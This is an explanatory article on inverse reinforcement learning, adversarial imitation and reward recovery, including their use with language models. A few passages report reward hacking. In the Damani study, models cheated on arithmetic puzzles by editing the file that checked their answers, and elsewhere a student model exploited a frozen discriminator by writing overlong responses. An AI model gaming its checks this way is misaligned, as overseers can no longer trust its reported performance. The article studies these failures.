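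According to the Google Maps study, margin methods take little compute to train because they only need a shortest-path planner, but they handle real-world noise poorly and have become less popular than probabilistic methods. The study also describes a method that includes both as special cases, modelling a traveller who chooses noisily for the next H steps and then follows the best path to the destination. Setting H to 0 gives Maximum Margin Planning, with the margin terms absorbed into the reward, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy. Setting H to 10 gave the most accurate results and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.

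Gammelli and colleagues' 2026 textbook still teaches both maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods, and recommends maximum entropy when "a distribution of reward functions is more appropriate". That wording is misleading because the textbook's equations, like Ziebart and colleagues', define a distribution over trajectories and return one weight vector. Estimating how uncertain the reward is requires a different method, such as the Bayesian approach that Brown and Niekum used. Gleave and Toyer caution that Bayesian methods have proved hard to use beyond fairly simple environments.

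### Stating how imperfect the expert is

An observer may know roughly how far an expert falls short without knowing which mistakes it makes. In the method that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes, the observer sets an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss of value and keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The limit resembles slack, but the observer fixes it in advance instead of letting the optimisation choose any amount in exchange for a penalty.

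The same idea works well for the expert at (2, 1). If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as the true weights do, the expert trails C by exactly 1 point under every such reward. If the observer declares a limit of 1, the expert's gaps to B and D restrict the ratio w₂/w₁ to between 1/2 and 3. An observer would get the same range from watching C, the best policy, even though this expert never comes close to C. A looser limit of 1.4 widens the range to between 1/4 and about 5.7, and no such reward satisfies a limit below 1.

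Each additional demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. The paper proves that imperfect demonstrators can identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal if their behaviour is varied enough and the declared limits are close to their real shortfalls. It also constructs cases in which maximum entropy keeps a fixed error even as the demonstrators come arbitrarily close to covering the best behaviour. Maximum entropy tends to give a high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

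In one experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked as if the others did not exist. The researchers measured how far the best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy, but from 0.389 to 0.043 with declared limits. A constant reward would make this shortfall zero, so the method also needs the baseline rule described earlier.

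A second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of up to five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made errors with the others. The researchers tested whether the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with at most one error. With declared limits, it did so 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent a constant reward would get. The limits are often unknown in practice, so the researchers suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

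## What changes when the reward and the learner are treated as opponents in a game?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between finding reward weights that score the expert above the learner and training a policy that removes this lead. These steps are moves in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The reward player chooses w, the learner chooses a policy or a mixture of policies, and the reward player's payoff is the expert's lead, w·µ_E − w·µ(π). With some other sets of permitted rewards, the learner can beat the expert.

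### Why separating and matching are the same question

In the 2004 version, the reward player can use any w of length at most 1, and the learner can use any mixture of the policies found so far. Either player could move first:

- If the reward player moves first, the learner answers with the policy on its list that scores highest under w. The best result for the reward player is the margin t.
- If the learner moves first, the reward player answers with the weights that point from the learner's mixture to the expert. The expert's lead is then the distance between them, and the best result for the learner is the distance from µ_E to the convex hull of its policies.

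A player never does worse by moving second, so the margin cannot exceed the distance. Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for finite games, and its extension to convex sets like these implies that the order of play does not change the value of the game. The margin and the distance are therefore equal, as the earlier geometric argument also showed.

A margin of zero means that for every permitted reward, some policy on the list does at least as well as the expert, though the policy may differ from reward to reward. By the theorem, this is equivalent to a distance of zero, which means that a single mixture of the policies matches the expert under every permitted reward.

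### Weights with known signs

Syed and Schapire allowed only weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer has to define each feature so that more of it is never worse. In their driving simulator, for example, the collision feature is 0 during a collision and ½ otherwise. The learner then looks for the mixture ψ that achieves

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·µ(ψ) − w·µ_E].

The worst w for the learner puts all its weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest, so v* is the largest lead the learner can guarantee in every feature at once.

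The value of the game to the learner is never negative. For any fixed w, an optimal policy does at least as well as the expert, so a learner that chooses its policy after seeing w can always match the expert. By the minimax theorem, a learner that moves first can also guarantee this, whichever w is chosen afterward.

v* can be positive when the expert is imperfect. Policy C, at (3, 2), has one more unit of each feature than the expert at (2, 1), so it outscores the expert by w₁ + w₂ = 1 under every allowed reward. No mixture can guarantee a larger lead, because C is the best policy under w = (0.5, 0.5) and its lead there is exactly 1. The 2004 algorithm copies this expert because it also allows rewards with negative weights, under which C may be worse than the expert.

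The learner beats the expert here because the designer has given it the signs of the weights, so it can do worse than the expert if a sign is wrong. If the true weights were (0, −1), C would be worth −2 and the expert −1. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negation when its sign is uncertain. But then any lead over the expert in the feature is a deficit in its negation, so v* falls to 0. If every feature has its negation, the learner is back to copying the expert.

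Syed and colleagues treat the number of features as a measure of how little information the learner has about the reward. With one feature, the reward is known, but when every action in every state has its own feature, the learner has essentially no information about which policies are better.

Solving this game still does not identify the reward. In the example, any allowed weights with a ratio w₂/w₁ between ½ and 3 are equally good for the reward player.

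### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, far too many to list. Syed and Schapire therefore adapted a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games:

1. Give all k features the same weight.
2. Train an optimal policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by a factor below 1, using a smaller factor the further the policy is ahead of the expert in that feature. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
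4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and return a mixture that picks each of the T policies with equal probability.

The factor in step 3 is β raised to the power [(1 − γ)(µᵢ − µ_E,ᵢ) + 2]/4, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)). Since β is less than 1, features in which the learner lags behind the expert gain weight relative to the others.

For the expert at (2, 1), C is the best policy under equal weights. It is 1 ahead of the expert in both features, so the weights never change and the algorithm chooses C in every round. If C is unavailable, the algorithm starts with B, which is 2 ahead in the first feature and 1 behind in the second. It then shifts weight to the second feature until D, which is 2 behind in the first and 2 ahead in the second, becomes the better policy. Over many rounds, the mixture approaches four-sevenths B and three-sevenths D, at about (2.29, 1.29). This mixture beats the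 expert by 2/7 under every allowed reward, while B and D each lose to the expert under some allowed rewards.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Each round's policy is optimal for that round's weights, so its lead over the expert is at least v*.
2. Freund and Schapire's theorem states that the changing weights do almost as well for the reward player, on average, as the best fixed weights. The shortfall is of order √(ln k/T).
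3. Under any fixed weights, the learner's average lead is therefore at least v* minus a small error. The average lead of the T policies is also the lead of their mixture.

The bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's theorem. In the earlier example with two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and an estimated expert, the bound falls from 903,000 rounds to about 281,000. With 64 features, it falls from 38 million to 1.7 million. Part of this gain comes from an unnecessary logarithm in the 2004 proof. Without it, the older bound would be 80,000 rounds for two features and 2.6 million for 64, so the new bound would then be smaller only when there are many features.

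Syed and colleagues later showed that a single linear programme can solve the game when the states can be listed and the transition probabilities are known. Its variables are the expected discounted numbers of times the learner takes each action in each state. The constraints require the discounted visits to each state to equal its starting probability plus γ times the discounted visits that lead to it. The programme maximises the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any feature. In their experiments, it ran up to about 100 times faster than the multiplicative-weights algorithm.

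### Driving better than the expert

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection method in the driving simulator. The features measured the car's speed, whether it stayed on the road and whether it avoided collisions. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, and the other was the bad driver described earlier. In a third test, the algorithm had no expert and searched for the policy with the best worst-case value.

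| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert and projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert and projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |

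The learner given the bad expert's demonstrations drove the same way, by these measures, as the learner given none, so its good driving came from the signs of the features.

The fast expert's demonstrations affected the learner, partly for the worse. Because an allowed reward could depend only on speed, the learner had to keep up with the expert, and it had 0.5 collisions per second, while the learner without an expert had none. For someone who cares mainly about safety, the algorithm would produce a better driver without those demonstrations.

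### From weights to a learned discriminator

A linear reward player can exploit only differences in the chosen features. If these leave out something important, the learner can match them all and still behave quite differently from the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the weights with a discriminator D, a neural network that estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the learner. The two networks compete over

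E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

The first term is a discounted total over the learner's behaviour, and the second is the corresponding total over the expert's. H(π) measures the randomness of the policy, and λ sets its weight. Training the discriminator raises the expression by pushing D towards 1 for the learner and 0 for the expert. Training the learner lowers it, using log D as the cost of each action.

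The algorithm takes a small step on each network in turn. The earlier method by Ho, Gupta and Ermon worked similarly but used a linear cost.

The expert's linear lead has been replaced by how well a classifier can tell the two apart, which also changes the distance that the learner minimises:

| Method | What the opponent can choose | What the learner minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Weights of length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature expectations |
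| Syed and Schapire | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Largest shortfall in any one feature |
| Ho and Ermon | Any classifier of state–action pairs | Jensen–Shannon divergence between visit frequencies |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. A learner that reduces it to zero has therefore copied the expert's behaviour completely, as long as the demonstrations represent that behaviour accurately.

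At that point, however, the discriminator no longer gives the learner a useful signal. If the learner visits a state-action pair with frequency p and the expert visits it with frequency q, the discriminator maximises p log D + q log(1 − D), which gives D = p/(p + q). The learner's cost is log D. For p = 0.02 and q = 0.06, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. If the frequencies are reversed, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. Because the learner minimises this cost, it shifts towards pairs that the expert visits more often than it does.

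When p = q everywhere, D is ½ and the cost is −0.69 for every state-action pair that the expert or the learner visits. The objective does not constrain D for pairs that neither visits. If D is ½ for those pairs too, the cost is constant and every policy is optimal, so a run in which the learner matches the expert perfectly ends with a degenerate reward. The linear game has the same problem, because its margin falls to zero when the learner matches the expert.

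Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, using recordings of about 50 state–action pairs each. On the larger tasks, the learner almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. It matched the expert at controlling a humanoid body, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. Learners with linear costs did well on the simplest tasks but did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching with a robot arm. The new method needed few recordings but a lot of practice, about as much as the original experts needed when trained on the true reward.

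### Matching moments

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) returns to a linear payoff but lets the opponent choose any function f from a class assumed to contain the reward. A moment is the average of such a function over a policy's behaviour, so feature expectations are moments. If the learner matches the expert's moment for every f in the class, it also matches the expert's value under the true reward.

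*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021), a plain-language account of this work, argues for an adversary because nobody knows in advance which measure of difference suits a task. If half the demonstrations swerve left around a tree and half swerve right, a poorly chosen measure can favour a policy that averages the two and hits the tree. Minimising the largest difference across a class of measures limits the difference under every measure in the class.

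What the opponent is able to compare determines the guarantee. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the average payoff per step that the opponent can still find:

| What the opponent compares | What the learner needs | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | Recordings and a simulator | Order εT |
| Actions in states the expert visited | Recordings only | Order εT² |
| Actions in states the learner visits | A simulator and an expert who answers questions | Order εHT |

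H is roughly the number of steps the expert would need to recover from a mistake. Ignoring constants, with T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first bound is 1 and the second is 100. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can fall more than 200 short of the expert's total reward, so the second bound guarantees very little.

Behavioural cloning belongs in the second row. One small mistake can take a cloned driver into a situation that no recording covers, and the driver may then keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive. Swamy and colleagues constructed cases where the loss does grow with T², so a better analysis could not remove the problem.

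One way to solve these games is for one player to adjust slowly, based on the whole history, while the other plays its best response to the latest move. Syed and Schapire's algorithm does this by changing the reward weights slowly and fully training a policy in each round.

### Learning to answer from demonstrations

We can treat a question to a language model as a state and the whole answer as a single action. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a model on example answers, is then a form of behavioural cloning. It raises the probability of the demonstrated answers, even when many others would be just as good.

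Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, assume that the reward belongs to a known set of candidates, and they assume nothing about how the expert chooses among good answers. They prove that maximising likelihood can fail in this setting. In one of their examples, the possible answers are 0 and 1, and the expert always answers 0. Only 0 is correct under one of the two candidate rewards, while both answers are correct under the other.

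A model can choose, from all policies that are optimal for either reward, one that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. It then correctly answers questions it has seen. On a new question it may answer 1, because the second reward allows it, but that answer is wrong if the first reward is the true one. A learner that has to do well under both rewards would answer 0.

The new learner closely resembles Syed and Schapire's, reduced to a single step, but needs only one pass through the data. With an optimal expert, the number of demonstrations the learner needs grows as log|R|/ε, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards, compared with log|R|/ε² in Syed and Schapire's analysis. For ε = 0.01, this is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants. If the expert is far from optimal, the number for the new learner also grows as log|R|/ε².

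Chakraborty and Ma (2026) showed in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that giving more than one answer removes this penalty. Suppose only one of two answers is correct, and a demonstrator picks it 52 per cent of the time. A learner that can give only one answer needs thousands of demonstrations to tell which one the demonstrator picks more often, but a learner that can give two returns both.

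If the learner gives two or more answers per question, the 1/ε rate holds for any demonstrator, even when one policy has to compete with the demonstrator under every candidate reward, as in Syed and Schapire's game. But the comparison counts only the learner's best answer, so in practice someone still has to identify it.

### Language models against discriminators

Other recent work trains language models against a discriminator. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, using only its text. The discriminator scores each response, and its loss is −log σ(teacher's score − student's score), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the teacher's score rises relative to the student's, so it acts as a soft version of the margin. *Persistent Negatives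 for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a later paper on the same game, also says that training the discriminator widens the score margin between teacher and student.

GPT-4o graded the results on held-out chat prompts. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on the teacher's responses and 52.1 after the game. The teacher scored 51.7.

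Ye and colleagues also trained a discriminator once and then froze it. Within about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm replaces its reward every round for a similar reason, since the best policy under one round's reward may be worse than the expert.

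*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the game to teach models to reason before answering. A single language model both answers questions and acts as a critic that tries to tell its own answers from the expert's. They found that a critic shown one answer at a time can only guess as the model approaches the expert, which makes training unstable. Their critic therefore compares an expert answer with a model answer and can declare a tie, which gives both roles a partial reward.

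They tested the method on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry, with GPT-5 judging the poems against ones by human experts:

| Task (model size) | Fine-tuning | Game | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems solved (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Wins against expert poems (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

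Training through the game gave much of the benefit of an answer checker without using one. On the mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 41.3 per cent with the full method, 38.6 without ties and 36.9 without paired comparisons. The largest drop, to 35.4, came from removing the store of old answers, which keeps the critic from forgetting earlier mistakes. Abbeel and Ng's list of old policies serves a similar purpose.

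When a checker is available, it can be combined with the discriminator. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a checker's score of 0 or 1 by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a demonstrator produced the answer. With an ideal discriminator and a learner that matches the demonstrations, every correct answer receives a reward of ½ and every wrong one receives 0. The reward therefore still separates correct answers from wrong ones after the discriminator stops being informative. Like the known signs in Syed and Schapire's game, the checker adds information that the demonstrations lack.

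The combined reward raised accuracy at fixing bugs from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Models trained with the checker alone tended to rewrite the code completely. In another test, models could cheat on arithmetic puzzles by editing the file that checked their answers. Models trained with the checker alone cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. With the discriminator, the rate fell to 1 per cent, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. They caution that the method won't always prevent cheating.

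A discriminator can use any difference between the expert and the learner, including irrelevant ones. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable, but the result then depends again on the designer's choice of features.

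*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem by changing the labels. It labels the model's reasoning as good when the model's answer matches the expert's, and it inserts errors into some expert reasoning to create bad examples in the expert's style. If all expert reasoning were labelled good and all model reasoning bad, the critic would learn to recognise style. Matching the expert's answer is an imperfect test, because flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer.

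## Is a reward that detects the expert a statement of the goal?

A discriminator distinguishes the expert from the learner. Abbeel and Ng called their result a reward function, but its separating weights do the same thing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, preferred the "less-loaded word" classifier in his Arbital essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*.

The essay compares the 2004 algorithm with Christiano's training proposal. In each round of the algorithm, a support vector machine finds a classifier that distinguishes the human from every strategy the learner has tried so far. The learner then looks for a strategy that the classifier labels as human. Christiano calls the match between the two schemes essentially perfect, apart from two simplifying assumptions in the 2004 version. It assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, so a linear classifier is enough,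 and that the learner can do as well as the human under any linear reward.

### Two readings of the classifier

On one reading, the method is imitation, with reinforcement learning as the tool for reproducing the expert's behaviour. Christiano concludes that the learner will never outperform the expert and will copy every quirk that shows up in the feature totals. In the driving simulator, for example, the learner copied a driver who tried to hit other cars. The closest mixture of policies can't outperform the expert by more than ε, but a person may still pick a policy from the list that beats the expert.

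Christiano also defends calling the classifier a "reward function", because it is supposed to converge towards a reward for successful human-like performance, or at least a sufficient criterion for it. Any strategy that meets a sufficient criterion is good, though some good strategies may not meet it.

### A player who collects stars

In Christiano's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. The classifier may then learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A machine trained on that rule may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

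Suppose the features are the score and the number of stars per game, and the human's point is (10, 1). The machine can play in style X, at (10, 0), or in style Y, at (2, 0.2), where it chases stars, rarely gets one and neglects the score. A run that starts from X goes as follows:

1. The human differs from X only in the star, so the first weights are (0, 1) and the margin is 1. Y has more stars than X, so the machine switches to Y.
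2. The weights that put the human furthest ahead of both styles are proportional to (1, 40). When they are scaled to length 1, the margin is 0.9997.
3. X and Y have equal value under these weights, so the next round of training can only return one of them again. The margin stays where it is, and the algorithm never stops.

| Weights on score and stars | Human | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
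| (1, 40) | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 0), score alone | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The closest mixture uses X 99.7 per cent of the time and scores 9.98 on average, so a user who stops the run and deploys the mixture gets a good player. A user who keeps the reward and trains a new machine on it may get either style, because X and Y earn the same reward even though X scores 10 and Y scores 2. A tiny error can break the tie. If the machine estimates Y's stars at 0.19 instead of 0.2, the weights become (1, 42) and Y earns more reward than X.

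Even the good mixture depends on the units. If the engineer counts each star as 10 units, so that the human has 10 of each feature, the closest mixture uses Y 29 per cent of the time and its average score falls to 7.6. At 20 units or more per star, the closest mixture uses Y all the time.

The weight of 40 is the machine's own exchange rate between points and stars, since moving from X to Y loses 8 points and gains a fifth of a star. It doesn't measure how much the human values a star. When the expert can do something the learner can't, the separating reward describes that difference in ability.

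The guarantee fails here because Abbeel and Ng's proof of Theorem 1 requires each new policy to score at least as much as the expert under the current weights. This is true if both act in the same decision process, because the learner can then use the expert's policy. Here, the machine's best result under (0, 1) is 0.2 and the human's is 1, so the distance between them need not keep shrinking. The mixture's loss is still at most that distance, about 1, but the user can no longer choose a smaller tolerance. The loss is 0.025 if only the score matters, but nearly the human's entire reward if only stars matter.

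*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) formalizes this situation. The expert demonstrates under one set of transition probabilities, and the learner acts under another without knowing the expert's.

### Passing one test or all of them

The star example also counts against treating a single reward as a sufficient criterion. Under the reward (1, 40), any policy worth at least 50 does at least as well as the human. A more capable machine could reach 50 with 1.25 stars per game and a score of zero. The sufficient criterion is to do at least as well as the human under every permitted reward, which means matching the expert's features.

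A learned discriminator has the same limitation. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proves that the ideal reward for a response is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of giving it divided by the learner's, plus a constant. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, and the learner does the reverse. A's reward is then 2.77 higher than B's. The two rewards are equal when the learner matches the teacher. If the learner then gives A 90 per cent of the time, B's reward is 0.81 higher than A's, even if A is the correct answer and the teacher's Bs were mistakes.

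As the learner improves, a discriminator may also turn to differences that have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. Standard adversarial imitation failed on all four of their main tasks, apparently because the discriminator used details such as the positions of irrelevant objects. They made two changes:

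- They checked whether the discriminator could tell the human from the learner in the first frames of an episode, before either had done anything useful. If it could, they trained it to stop using those cues.
- They cut the learner's episodes short, so that successful behaviour remained rare among the examples labelled as the learner's.

With both changes, the learner matched the human demonstrators on all four tasks. The second change addresses a problem that Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) studied in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The discriminator is trained to score the learner's episodes low even when they succeed, and the researchers found that this significantly hinders learning.

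There is some evidence that the reward can capture the goal when its labels depend on quality instead of authorship. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses such labels, and its reward was also useful outside training. Using it to choose the best of 16 attempts raised the share of correct answers by up to 17.4 percentage points, and the reward carried over to other tasks and models in most settings. A reward that only recognised the expert's style would not help much in ranking a model's own attempts.

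### Copying an expert who is out of reach

Christiano raised a more general objection in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. In his example, a human stacks blocks successfully 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the human does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by knocking the blocks over every time, because the human never stacks them slowly.

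How badly imitation goes wrong depends on what the detector can measure. In the first two rows of this table, the learner matches average features as closely as possible. In the third, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Ho and Ermon's learner does the same, but also receives a bonus for randomness.

| What the detector measures | How often the best imitator stacks the blocks |
|---|---|
| Whether the blocks end up stacked | 95% |
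| That, and whether the attempt took over 5 seconds | 47.5% |
| Everything about the attempt | 0% |

In the second row, the separating weights are proportional to (1, −1), so slow success and quick failure are both worth 0. This is the same indifference as in the star game. In the first row, the robot usually does what its designer wants, but it fails on purpose in 5 per cent of attempts.

A toy experiment in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* illustrates the third row. The teacher's outputs had several peaks, but the student could produce only a single bell curve. When trained against a discriminator, the student concentrated on a part of the teacher's behaviour that it could reach. The researchers count this as an advantage, and it is one if the reachable part is good, but the part that the block-stacking robot can reach is failure.

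Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, proposed deliberately choosing measurements that score an imitator more heavily on the aspects of human behaviour that matter, for example by matching only certain averages. One of her examples is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. She was unsure how safe the approach would be, because a machine that does part of a task differently from a human might do that part dangerously. The designer also has to know which aspects matter, which is already much of what a statement of the goal would contain.

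### Changing the demonstration

Christiano's remedy is for the human to adapt. In the star game, the human inspects the classifier, sees that it identifies them by the stars they collect, and stops collecting them. They then train a new classifier and repeat the process. If the human can still score 10 without stars, the demonstration moves to (10, 0) and style X matches it exactly.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets out the general version. The human always completes the task and, subject to that, tries to look like the machine, while the machine tries to look like the human. The argument that this works has three steps:

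1. Assume that the classifier can learn to tell success from failure.
2. The human always succeeds, so if the machine fails, the classifier can tell them apart.
3. Training therefore gets stuck only if the classifier can divide the successful methods into two groups, such that the machine can't learn any method in the "human" group and the human can't learn any in the "machine" group.

Christiano says that the machine can learn whatever lies in the "intersection" of the human's abilities and its own. This can be much less than either can do alone. For example, if the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the intersection contains no way to move.

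The remedy can also make the machine perform worse. Suppose that avoiding stars distracts the human and reduces their score to 9. The machine could score 10, but the mixture closest to the human's behaviour uses Y an eighth of the time, which brings its average down to 9. If the run starts from X, the first separating reward penalises higher scores.

The human also has to understand the classifier. If it has two or 15 weights, they can read the numbers, but with a neural network they would need explanations of its judgements or feedback detailed enough for trial and error. Christiano calls the procedure labour-intensive and suggests using it only for occasional decisions once the machine is deployed. The system would pause, the human would choose an action without seeing the machine's, and the classifier would predict which action was the human's.

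The remedy works because the human knows that stars are optional. The original demonstration doesn't show this, so the human has to supply part of the goal by deciding what to leave out.

### Evidence that adapted teaching helps

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, showed that an optimal policy can be a poor demonstration. Their example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner matches features but can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. The learner could match the teacher's time in the middle cell by doing the same at the left-hand end, which earns −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the cell to its right, the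 teacher earns only 0.25, but the worst deterministic policy that matches this demonstration earns −0.25.

Haug and colleagues bound the possible loss with a number they call the teaching risk, which is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner cannot perceive. When the true weights have length 1, the risk ranges from 0 to 1, and in the example it is 1. They suggest reducing it by giving the learner the missing features. That would not help in the star game, where the learner can see the stars but can't collect them.

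Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, automated the teacher's side. Their teacher is a program with full information about its surroundings, and the student has to copy it from more limited observations, such as camera images. They penalised the teacher for entering situations where the student would act differently. In a maze where the student could not tell the safe path from lava, the teacher learned to walk around the maze, and the student followed it to the goal in every test. On two harder tasks, the penalty and a related training step raised the student's success rate:

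| Task | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone past obstacles | 38% | 46% |
| Opening a drawer with a robot arm | 61% | 88% |

The teachers succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on both tasks, so the students failed mainly because of what they could not see. The experiments support adapting the demonstration, but they do not test the hardest part of Christiano's proposal. The researchers trained the teacher on a reward they had written, so nobody had to infer one, and no human had to work out what to change.

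A similar gap appears when a language model, the student, learns from a teacher that is a copy of itself that has seen the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on partial solutions that had gone wrong. The teacher recovered a correct answer 77 per cent of the time, and the student 37 per cent. The student cannot fully match choices that depend on text it never sees, and under a standard training objective it can at best average over them. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), concludes that giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student could reconstruct it, and harmful if the student would have to guess or memorise it.

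### Imitation as an aim in AI alignment

Despite his doubts, Christiano did not reject imitation. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that much of machine learning already relies on it, since translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy human labellers. He expects the difficulty in scaling up such techniques to be that they may stop working, rather than that they will become dangerous.

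In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one of Christiano's, and explain why they think each is mistaken. Their conclusion is about systems trained by supervised learning, and it does not settle whether an imitator that falls short of the human will be useful.

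Many safety researchers had dismissed imitation because it seemed unable to exceed human ability. Christiano replies that the expert can use AI assistants while demonstrating, so the demonstrated behaviour can be far beyond what an unaided human could do. He thinks a bigger problem is that copying how someone achieves a goal is often harder than achieving it another way.

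## What happens when the method is used to recover the training goals of language models?

A human driver's real reward is unknown, so most tests of inverse reinforcement learning outside toy problems can only compare behaviour. Language models are an exception because developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second program, the reward model, learns from people's judgements to score answers, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Researchers can run the reward model on any text and compare its scores with those of a reward recovered from the language model's behaviour.

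In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024) used a maximum-margin method to try to recover the training goals of two small Pythia language models. They first trained the models, which had 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The true reward was the score from a toxicity classifier, which they used in place of human judges. The prompts were the openings of 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic.

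### The expert and its only rival

The expert is the language model after RLHF, and it is compared with the same model before RLHF. Both models complete the same prompts, which produces pairs of texts. The algorithm Joselowitz and colleagues published is a version of Abbeel and Ng's loop, in which the learner trains a new policy in every round. Doing this with a language model would take a lot of compute, so in practice they used the pre-RLHF model for comparison throughout.

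The reward is a neural network, built from the base language model, that gives each text a single score. Let x be the score of the expert's text minus that of its rival's text. Training minimises a loss of −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so a wrongly ranked pair counts double. This loss is Ng and Russell's penalty from 2000 with its sign reversed.

Ng and Russell also limited the size of the weights, but this loss does not. Once a network ranks the pairs correctly, doubling its scores always lowers the loss, so the result depends on when training stops. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

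### Agreement on labels and agreement between rewards

Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards by using them to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic and comparing the results with human labels. The best 70M reward classified 80.4 per cent of comments correctly, with an F1 score of 78.4 per cent. The best 410M reward classified 78.2 per cent correctly, with an F1 score of 71.6 per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that are flagged.

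Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the recovered scores with the original ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the rankings. As the 70M reward trained, its accuracy generally rose, but all three correlations stayed fairly low and unstable. They conclude that correlation alone is not enough to judge a recovered reward. A simpler reading is that the method had learned to detect toxicity without recovering the reward.

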